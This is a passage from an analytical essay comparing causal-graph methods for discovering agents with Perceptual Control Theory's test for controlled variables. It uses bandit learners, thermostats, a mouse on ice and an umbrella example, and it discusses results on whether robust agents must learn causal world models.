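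A model that learns to use group C has changed its rule if each turn is an episode, but if the whole session is one episode, its calls follow from a fixed rule that always included what to do when tools fail. Both descriptions predict the same calls. Everitt's appeal to repeated games therefore turns Carey's question about variables into one about where episodes begin and end.

In the same comments, Zachary Kenton expects that simplifying a model will rarely affect whether it contains any agents, even if it affects how many, though he says he has no results on this. Merging 90 turns into one session is a simplification that can remove the only agent in the model. The 2022 paper is more cautious and allows that such choices may affect whether agents are discovered. Everitt also narrows the claim in the later *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, writing that the algorithm finds agents from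 data "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

The dependence on episode boundaries is less of a problem if the purpose of the test determines them. A company worried about what a model will do during one long session should treat turns as episodes, because the model can adapt between turns. If the company wants to know whether a model will carry a new habit from one customer to the next, sessions are the better episodes. In both cases the experimenter can state the boundary in advance, and others can repeat the experiment.

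### Mechanisms that nobody sees directly

In his critique of Kenton and colleagues, Leventov argues that if we can't intervene on a mechanism and observe it only through its variable, it is "purely a product of the modeller's imagination" and could be anything. We see a payment rule, for example, only through payments. He would treat the mechanisms in the mouse example as beliefs stored in the mouse's brain. The arrows should then run the other way, from the position and the cheese to their mechanisms, because the mouse learns about the ice by slipping on it.

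The repeated-episode rule answers much of this, since it gives a way to set and measure a mechanism. An experimenter sets the payment rule by reprogramming the machine for every round, and measures it by counting payments. The count has a margin of error. If an arm pays in 70 out of 100 rounds, the standard error on its chance of paying is almost 5 percentage points. But a quantity we can estimate this well and change at will isn't imaginary. MacDermott and colleagues offer an equally tangible case, in which Mr Jones waters his lawn with a sprinkler. The lawn's mechanism is the way the grass responds to water, and anyone can change it by planting a type that needs less.

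Leventov has a point about learning, because an agent's estimate of a mechanism is different from the mechanism itself. When the experimenter withheld one payment from arm A, the learner's estimate fell to 9, but the rule for later rounds still paid 10. Kenton and colleagues' bandit graph, before they simplify it, contains the kind of arrows Leventov wants, from the first choice and reward to the next decision rule. A graph can include both the payment rule and the learner's estimate of it, as long as the modeller keeps the rounds separate.

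Leventov's argument still applies fully where nobody can set the mechanism. For example, an experimenter can't rerun the evolution of a reflex under different laws of physics. Kenton and colleagues advise using a variable only if it is clear how to measure it and intervene on it, and they extend this requirement to mechanisms. Leventov agrees with the advice but thinks it contradicts much of their paper.

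### Learning that takes time

Theorem 1 assumes that agents choose the best decision rule after any change of mechanism. The formalism doesn't represent the five rounds in which the bandit still picked an arm that no longer paid. Arguably, the graph doesn't need to show this learning, even in a theory that defines agents by their ability to adapt, because the experimenter waits until learning has settled after the intervention before measuring the rule.

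For some learners, waiting isn't enough. Suppose the experimenter restores A's payment of 10 as soon as the learner has switched to B. The estimates are now 5.9 for A and 6 for B. A learner that always picks the higher estimate will stay with B for good, although A pays more. An identical learner that never went through the five bad rounds still picks A. Both have settled under the same payment rule, but their decision rules differ. Kenton and colleagues assume that each intervention has a unique outcome, which is false for this learner. If the learner occasionally tried the other arm, one attempt would raise its estimate for A to 6.3, and it would switch back to A.

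If the change had lasted long enough for the exploring learner's estimate to fall to zero, recovery would take nine tries, or about 90 rounds at one try every ten rounds. Even if each of the six variables in the mouse example had only two values, leave-one-out discovery would involve 16 settings of the other four variables for each possible arrow, and these waits would add up because the learner would have to settle again after each change of mechanism. That takes little compute for a simulated bandit, but not for a large network that someone has to retrain each time.

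Leventov objects to the repeated-episode rule's assumption that a mechanism stays fixed within an episode, calling it "dangerously ignorant" for agents that can reflect and plan. A person who sees a technician empty machine A can change their policy without playing another round, and other players who know this can plan around it. The modeller can handle such cases by shortening the episodes, so that seeing the technician and making the next choice fall in separate episodes. If the modeller merges the rounds, the graph can no longer show that a single event changed the person's policy.

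The last difficulty is with the second condition for a terminal edge, which requires the decision rule to stop responding once the choice has no effect on the reward. The experimenter can test this by making both arms give the same reward. If both give 10, the simple learner stays with A. If both give nothing, its estimate for A falls below 6, it switches to B, its estimate for B falls in turn, and it alternates between the arms from then on. Its choices therefore depend on the size of the reward even when they can't influence it, so the condition, read literally, is not met and Algorithm 2 finds no agent. A model that followed Ye's instruction to change groups after every failure would also fail the condition if failures came at random.

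The theorem still holds, because it assumes that agents break ties consistently and this learner doesn't. But learners that switch options after a poor result are common, and the tendency to switch that excludes this learner from the theorem also led it away from A when A stopped giving rewards. An experimenter could relax the condition by testing whether the learner comes to favour one arm, since in the alternating case it ends up choosing each arm equally often.

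## When one intervention can be translated into the other

A bandit learner eventually abandons an arm that has stopped giving rewards, but it can do nothing about a single missing reward. A thermostat counteracts the cold on a cold night immediately but never changes its rule. The table compares these two systems with the others. Actions "work differently" when, for example, a heater cools the room or the ice reverses a mouse's choice.

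| System | Does it cancel a one-off disturbance? | Does its rule change when its actions work differently? | What adapts the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwork toy that always goes right | No | No | Nothing |
| Clockwork mouse that always runs back to the right | Mostly | No | Nothing |
| Live mouse with one move | No | Yes | Learning from earlier trials |
| Live mouse with a second move | Mostly | Yes | Learning from earlier trials |
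| Thermostat | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Thermostat with its designers | Yes | Yes, in the next model | The designers |
| Watt's governor | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Person tracking a cursor | Yes | Yes, about half a second after a reversal | The person, perhaps through a higher control loop |
| Chicks whose food runs away | Not tested | Mostly not, within 100 trials | Unclear |
| Bandit learner | No | Yes, after several rounds | The update of its estimates |
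| Frozen policy without memory | Depends on the policy | No | Nothing, unless somebody retrains it |
| Language model whose tools stop working | Not tested | Yes, to varying degrees, if each turn is an episode | Results stored in the context |

All four combinations of yes and no results occur, so the result of one test doesn't predict the result of the other. But both tests may use the same physical act. For example, an experimenter might light a stove once in one test and every evening in the other.

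### A changed mechanism as a disturbance

Suppose an experimenter changes the feedback function in q = k·o + d from k to k′. Then

q = k′·o + d = k·o + d + (k′ − k)·o

The right-hand side is the original equation with an extra term, so on any single occasion, or along any one trajectory, the change has the same effect on q as a disturbance of (k′ − k)·o. This derivation comes from neither literature, but it requires only the loop equation.

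Reversing the heater changed k from 1 to −1, so the equivalent disturbance is −2h. The thermostat drove its output h to the limit of 30, which makes the disturbance −60. The unheated room is at 10 degrees, so the disturbance brings it to 10 + 30 − 60 = −20 degrees, the temperature the reversed heater produced. An experimenter could get the same result by leaving the heater unchanged and cooling the room by 60 degrees with a refrigeration unit.

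The two experiments match only if the output is 30.

| Heater output | Room with the reversed heater | Room with a normal heater and 60 degrees of cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −50 |
| 9 | 1 | −41 |
| 30 | −20 | −20 |

In the first case, a person who wants a warm room can make it warmer by switching the heater off. In the second case, switching it off would make the room even colder. A disturbance by definition doesn't depend on the system's action, but (k′ − k)·o does, so no disturbance can stand in for a change in k across all the actions a system might take.

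The exception is a system whose action never varies. If the heater is jammed at 9, reversing its output to −9 is exactly equivalent to cooling the room by 18 degrees.

A milder change shows the same mismatch. When the heater is half as effective, the thermostat's output settles at 16.36 and the room at 18.18 degrees. A normal heater with 8.18 degrees of constant cooling gives the same temperature. But if the weather turns 5 degrees colder, the room with the weak heater cools by 0.91 degrees and the other room by 0.5. The fraction of a disturbance that remains is 1/(1 + kG), and only weakening the heater changes k. An experimenter can therefore tell which of the two changes has occurred by adding a second disturbance.

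The experimenter could also record −2h minute by minute in a house with a reversed heater and reproduce it as cooling in a second house with a normal heater. Identical thermostats would follow the same course in both houses, because the recorded course satisfies their equations. People controlling the heating might not, because turning it down would make the first house warmer and the second colder. The recorded cooling matches the effect of reversing the heater only for the actions taken during the recording.

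### An object-level intervention as a mechanism intervention

The opposite translation is easier. Kenton and colleagues point out in a footnote that an intervention on an object-level variable can be viewed as intervening on its mechanism in a way that affects only that variable and no other mechanism.

For example, when the experimenter shoved the sliding mouse to the left, they in effect replaced the ice, for that one trial, with ice that always carries the mouse left. The shove acts along the arrow from the iciness to the mouse's position, but not along the arrow from the iciness to the mouse's decision rule.

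The footnote adds that the mechanism must have a setting that produces the imposed value. If the iciness is only the probability p that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, no value of p guarantees that the mouse ends up on the left whichever side it chooses. At p = 0, for example, a mouse that chose left ends up on the right. The modeller would have to allow for more kinds of ice.

Every disturbance therefore corresponds to some mechanism intervention with its effects on other mechanisms removed. For a thermostat, there are no such effects to remove. Ten degrees of extra cold produce the same output on a given night whether the cold is a one-off or permanent, announced or not. The distinction between a disturbance and a mechanism intervention affects the result only if an arrow leads from the changed mechanism to the system's decision rule. An experimenter can isolate that arrow's contribution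 by making the same change twice, once with the system's knowledge and once without. In the job market example, the firm hired everyone when it knew about the lottery and only graduates when it didn't.

### When a lasting disturbance calls for a new rule

Even if a disturbance is permanent and the system knows about it, the system may have no reason to change its rule. Suppose a system chooses o to bring k·o + d as close as possible to r, in the sense of minimising the expected squared error. The disturbance d varies from one occasion to the next. The best rule depends on whether the system sees d before it acts. (This second derivation, like the first, comes from neither literature.)

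If the system sees d, it can cancel it exactly with

o = (r − d)/k

This rule works for every value of d. Making some values of d more common changes how often the system produces each output but not the rule, while changing k changes the rule itself.

If the system can't see d, it has to choose one output for all occasions. Its expected squared error is

E[(k·o + d − r)²] = (k·o + E[d] − r)² + Var(d)

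where E[d] is the average disturbance and Var(d) its variance. The choice of o has no effect on the variance, and the other term is zero when

o = (r − E[d])/k

The best output now depends both on k and on the average disturbance.

Suppose two people want to keep identical rooms at 20 degrees. Each evening, one reads an accurate outdoor thermometer, works out d, the temperature the room would be without heating, and then sets the heater. The other programs a timer once for the whole season. Without heating, the rooms would be at 5 degrees on cold nights and 15 on mild ones.

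| Season | k | Rule of the person with the thermometer | Setting of the person with the timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold and mild nights equally common | 1 | 20 − d | 10 |
| Four nights in five cold | 1 | 20 − d | 13 |
| Equally common, but 0 and 20 degrees | 1 | 20 − d | 10 |
| Equally common, heater half as effective | 0.5 | 2(20 − d) | 20 |

Only the person with the timer responds to a colder season. An experimenter who changed only the weather might conclude that the person with the thermometer couldn't adapt, even though that person's rule already covered any weather. Changing the heater shows that both adapt. This supports Kenton and colleagues' decision to define agents by how they respond to changes in what their actions do, rather than to changes in their surroundings generally.

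The system's goal also matters, because lasting disturbances that don't depend on the action are more informative about systems that aim at a particular value than about systems that aim for as much of something as possible. The bandit learner never saw its rewards in advance, but adding 3 to both arms' rewards in every round gave it no reason to switch. Each extra unit is worth the same to it, so a constant addition doesn't affect which arm is better. The person with the timer wants an extra degree below 20 but not above it, so a constant shift in temperature changes the best setting.

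A system can also observe k. Suppose a light on the screen turns on when a computer mouse is reversed. A person can then follow the rule "move towards the target when the light is off and away from the target when the light is on". Reversing the mouse changes the person's movements but not this rule. Because the person sees the change before acting, the state of the mouse is an input to the rule, like the outdoor temperature. To test whether the rule adapts, an experimenter would have to change what the light indicates.

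### A controller that never sees the disturbance

A feedback controller can find the best output without sensing d or knowing its average. The first controller Kennaway simulated senses only q and accumulates the error. With k = 1 and a constant disturbance, its output settles at r − d. The output stops changing only when q equals r, so for other values of k it settles at (r − d)/k, provided k keeps its sign.

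This is the same formula as for the person with the thermometer, although the controller never changes its rule. An experimenter who inferred the rule from settled outputs would be misled by the same behavioural illusion as with the thermostat.

The difference appears when the sign of k is reversed. With k = −1, the formula still gives the output that would bring q to r, but each correction moves the controller's output further from that value. A person tracking a cursor, however, recovers from such a reversal.

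### Reading the dependence from a graph

Kenton and colleagues also have a general way to work out which mechanisms a decision rule depends on, using only the causal graph. The criterion is s-reachability, which Koller and Milch introduced in 2003 to find the decisions that are relevant to another decision in a game. The version that Kenton and colleagues use applies to all variables. To find out whether the mechanism of a variable V is relevant to a decision D, the modeller takes these steps:

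1. Add an extra cause, V̂, with an arrow to V.
2. Treat the decision D, and everything the agent observes before making it, as known.
3. Check whether V̂ could still provide information about any of the agent's utilities that D can affect. If so, V is s-reachable from D.

The last step follows the standard rules for reading statistical dependence from a causal graph. A known variable blocks any chain of arrows that passes through it. But knowing a common effect of two causes makes them statistically dependent. If the grass is wet and it hasn't rained, for instance, the sprinkler has probably been on.

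According to Kenton and colleagues' Lemma 3, an arrow runs from V's mechanism to D's decision rule exactly when V is s-reachable from D. The lemma relies on the same five assumptions as Theorem 1.

In the heating example, the decision is o, the temperature q depends on o and d, and a utility U depends on q. The extra cause of q always provides information about U, because the agent doesn't know q when it makes the decision. The decision rule therefore depends on the mechanism of q, which includes k. What the agent observes determines whether the rule also depends on the distribution of d.

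| What the agent observes before acting | Does the rule depend on k? | Does it depend on the distribution of d? |
|---|---|---|
| The disturbance d | Yes | No, because the known d blocks the chain from its extra cause to U |
| Nothing | Yes | Yes, because the chain through d and q is open |
| A noisy reading of d | Yes | Yes, because the agent knows the reading but not d itself |

The first two rows agree with the formulas. The third shows that an imperfect thermometer restores the dependence on the weather's distribution. Suppose the unheated room's temperature and the thermometer's error both follow normal distributions. If m is the season's average and s is the reading, the best estimate of d is

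m + w(s − m)

where w is the share of the variance in the readings that comes from the actual weather. With an average of 10 degrees and w = 0.8, a reading of 5 gives an estimate of 6 and an output of 14 (for k = 1). If the season's average falls to 7 and the spread stays the same, the same reading gives an estimate of 5.4 and an output of 14.6.

With a better thermometer, w is closer to 1 and the average matters less. At w = 0.99, the same change of season would alter the output by only 0.03. The graph would still contain the arrow, but an experimenter would probably not detect the effect.

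The thermometer is s-reachable too, because its reading is a common effect of the weather and the thermometer's accuracy. People who learn that their thermometer reads 2 degrees too high will subtract 2, but a thermostat doesn't correct for a candle placed beside it.

Changing the mechanism of an s-reachable variable doesn't always change the best decision. Making the weather more extreme, with the same average, left the timer at 10 even though an arrow runs from the weather's mechanism to the timer's setting. The criterion guarantees only that such a change would affect the best decision under some combination of mechanisms.

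People tracking a cursor don't see the disturbance, but they can learn something about it from the cursor's position. By the time they react, this information is always slightly out of date, so the best rule depends on how fast disturbances usually change. Even a person who has perfect eyesight and knows exactly what the handle does could have a reason to adopt a new rule when disturbances start changing faster.

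### The conditions together

A disturbance can replace a mechanism intervention in a test of whether a system adapts only if five conditions hold. No single source lists them all.

1. **Dependence on the action.** The disturbance must depend on the system's action in the same way as the change it replaces. Constant cooling can replace a lower intercept in the equation for a room's temperature, but not a reversed heater.
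2. **Persistence.** It must occur in every episode that the decision rule covers, like a payment that is missing in every round.
3. **Access.** Information about it must reach the process that adapts the rule, such as a person's learning or a manufacturer's design department, before the experimenter measures the rule.
4. **Observation.** The system must not already have a rule that takes the disturbance as an input. If it sees the disturbance accurately before acting, a change in how often each disturbance occurs gives it no reason to change the rule.
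5. **What the experimenter records.** The experimenter must measure the rule and not only a single output, because a fixed rule can produce a new output.

A stove that adds 4 degrees to a room can meet all of these conditions. If someone lights it every evening and tells the person with the timer about it at the start of the season, the best setting falls from 10 to 6. The experimenter can read the new rule from the timer.

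Lighting the stove, however often, doesn't meet the condition of access for the thermostat. The output drops and the room warms by only 0.4 degrees, but the rule doesn't change. If the designers count as part of the system, they have access, but they still have no reason to change a rule that works when the stove is lit.

The conditions don't guarantee that a rule will change, because the disturbance must also make a different rule better. Adding 3 to both arms of the bandit did not do this.

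### A setpoint or a utility

The two tests also describe a purpose in different terms. The test for the controlled variable yields a variable and its reference value, such as a room temperature of 20 degrees, while Algorithm 2 yields a decision variable and a utility variable. If temperature is the last variable in the model of the person with the timer, Algorithm 2 would label it a utility but would not show whether the person wanted 20 degrees, 25 degrees or as much heat as possible.

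This person wants the temperature to be close to 20, not as high as possible. The temperature counts as a utility because the model leaves out the person's comfort, just as the mouse's position did when the model left out the cheese.

A reference value provides the missing number but not the rest of the utility function. Suppose one person minimises the squared distance from 20 degrees and another minimises the distance itself. With an accurate thermometer, both follow the rule (20 − d)/k, so disturbing the temperature can't distinguish them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, and a classical result in the field is that behaviour doesn't generally determine the reward function. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* connects this result to the permissiveness of its own definition of agents.

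Without a thermometer, the two people set the timer differently. If four nights in five are cold, the person who minimises squared error sets it to 13, based on the average night. The other sets it to 15, based on the median night, which is cold. The second person gets exactly 20 degrees on most nights and 30 on the rest, while the first accepts 18 degrees on cold nights to make the largest error smaller. Hiding the disturbance can therefore show how people weigh large errors against small ones, which can't be learned from their reference value.

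The tests also differ in how they treat means and ends. When the mouse on the ice has a second move, the test for the controlled variable shows that the mouse controls its position, with the right-hand square as the reference value. Algorithm 2 identifies the cheese as the utility and the position as a means. If the cheese moves to the left and the mouse learns this, the reference value becomes the left-hand square.

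In the mouse example, the results of one test translate into those of the other. The arrow from the cheese distribution to the mouse's decision rule corresponds to a change in the reference value for the mouse's position. In Perceptual Control Theory, a higher-level loop that controls access to cheese would make this change.

This translation isn't always possible. The mouse with only one move has a utility but no controlled variable. The thermostat has a reference value, but Algorithm 2 finds a utility only if the model includes the people who designed or use the thermostat. Watt's governor controls the engine's speed but has no unique reference value.

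### Whether adaptation requires a model

A system that responds to changes in k might seem to need a model of what its actions do. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates (be isomorphic with it). They concluded that making a model is necessary, including for the brain.

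Kennaway rejects this view of control in his online essay *Without models*. He uses "model" to mean something whose parts relate to each other as the corresponding parts of the world do. He argues in the comments that a thermostat contains at most trivial models. Its sensor reading could count as a one-variable model of the temperature, but a thermometer has the same reading and controls nothing. The rule for switching the heating on and off explains the control, and that rule doesn't represent anything. The designer has a model, but the finished thermostat works without using it.

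The commenter SilasBarta proposes a broader definition, under which a controller has a model whenever it shares information with its environment. This definition counts thermometers as well as thermostats as having models. Another commenter objects that the designer's reasoning still explains why the thermostat works. Kennaway agrees that this reasoning explains why the thermostat exists, but says it doesn't explain how the thermostat operates once installed. The disagreement resembles the one about inherited agency, and both sides expect the same behavior from the thermostat.

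Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, reach a conclusion closer to Conant and Ashby's, but for a narrower class of systems. They study agents that make one decision and do well after many different local interventions on their environment. A local intervention changes a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on other variables, such as fixing it, adding a constant to it or swapping its two possible values. The environment may also undergo one of several such interventions, chosen at random with given probabilities.

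Their Theorem 1 concerns an agent that has the best policy for every such change. For almost all decision problems of the kind they consider, an observer who knows the utility function and these policies can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility.

A choice about an umbrella shows how a policy can reveal a probability. (The example is invented.) An agent scores 1 for carrying an umbrella when it rains or leaving it at home when it doesn't, and 0 otherwise. It normally rains with probability 0.2, but the observer doesn't know this. Now suppose an experimenter can make it rain with probability m, leaving the weather alone otherwise, and tells the agent what m is. The total chance of rain is

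m + (1 − m) × 0.2

Carrying the umbrella becomes the best choice when this reaches 0.5, at m = 0.375. An observer who sees the switch at that point can solve the equation for the 0.2. The observer can also find out what affects the rain by fixing other variables, such as air pressure, and repeating the procedure.

Theorem 2 allows for imperfect agents. If the agent may score up to 0.1 below the best expected score, it can switch its choice at any chance of rain between 45 and 55 per cent. The observer's estimate of the normal chance could then be anywhere from about 11 to 27 per cent. In general, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall when the shortfall is small. Theorem 3 gives the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes.

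The "almost all" in the theorem allows exceptions. In Richens and Everitt's example, one variable changes only the spread of another, and the agent's utility depends on the second variable's average. The best policy then stays the same when the first variable changes, so an observer can't learn about the influence from the policy. The person with the timer likewise ignored weather that became more extreme but kept the same average.

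Richens and Everitt assume that the decision doesn't influence the parts of the environment that affect the utility, so their results don't apply directly to control loops. The assumption holds for carrying an umbrella, which doesn't change the weather, but not for running a heater, which changes the temperature. They expected the results to extend to such cases. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that agents able to adapt to changes in their environment must have learned its causal model even when their actions affect it. Their example is an industrial robot that handles tools, moves around and transforms products. They also apply their results to sequences of decisions made with incomplete information.

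These theorems don't contradict Kennaway's claim about thermostats. A thermostat copes with a range of outdoor temperatures, but not with a reversed heater or a covered sensor. Richens and Everitt include the loss of an observation among the changes that an agent must handle, and a thermostat has no second rule for setting the heater without a reading. If a person who checked a thermometer each evening to set the heater could no longer see it, they would have to set the heater for an average night, and their choice would reveal what they knew about the weather.

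"Model" also has a weaker meaning in the theorems than in Kennaway's essay. Richens and Everitt show that a robust agent's policies contain the same information as an approximate causal model. This doesn't require a separate component whose parts correspond to the parts of the world. They criticise the popular reading of Conant and Ashby's theorem on similar grounds, arguing that the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, which could be trivial. They offer their own result as a more precise version.

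There is less to disagree about for a thermostat together with its designers, since Kennaway agrees that the designers have a model.

The bandit learner shows that a system can adapt its rule without such knowledge. Richens and Everitt set aside retraining and ask what an agent must know to do well as soon as it learns what has changed. The bandit has to lose several payments before it switches arms, and its estimates contain no information about why the arms pay. If somebody told it that the payments were about to swap, it couldn't use the information. Kenton and colleagues' definition counts a rule that changes through trial and error as well as one that changes through foresight, so it covers some systems that have no causal model even in Richens and Everitt's sense.
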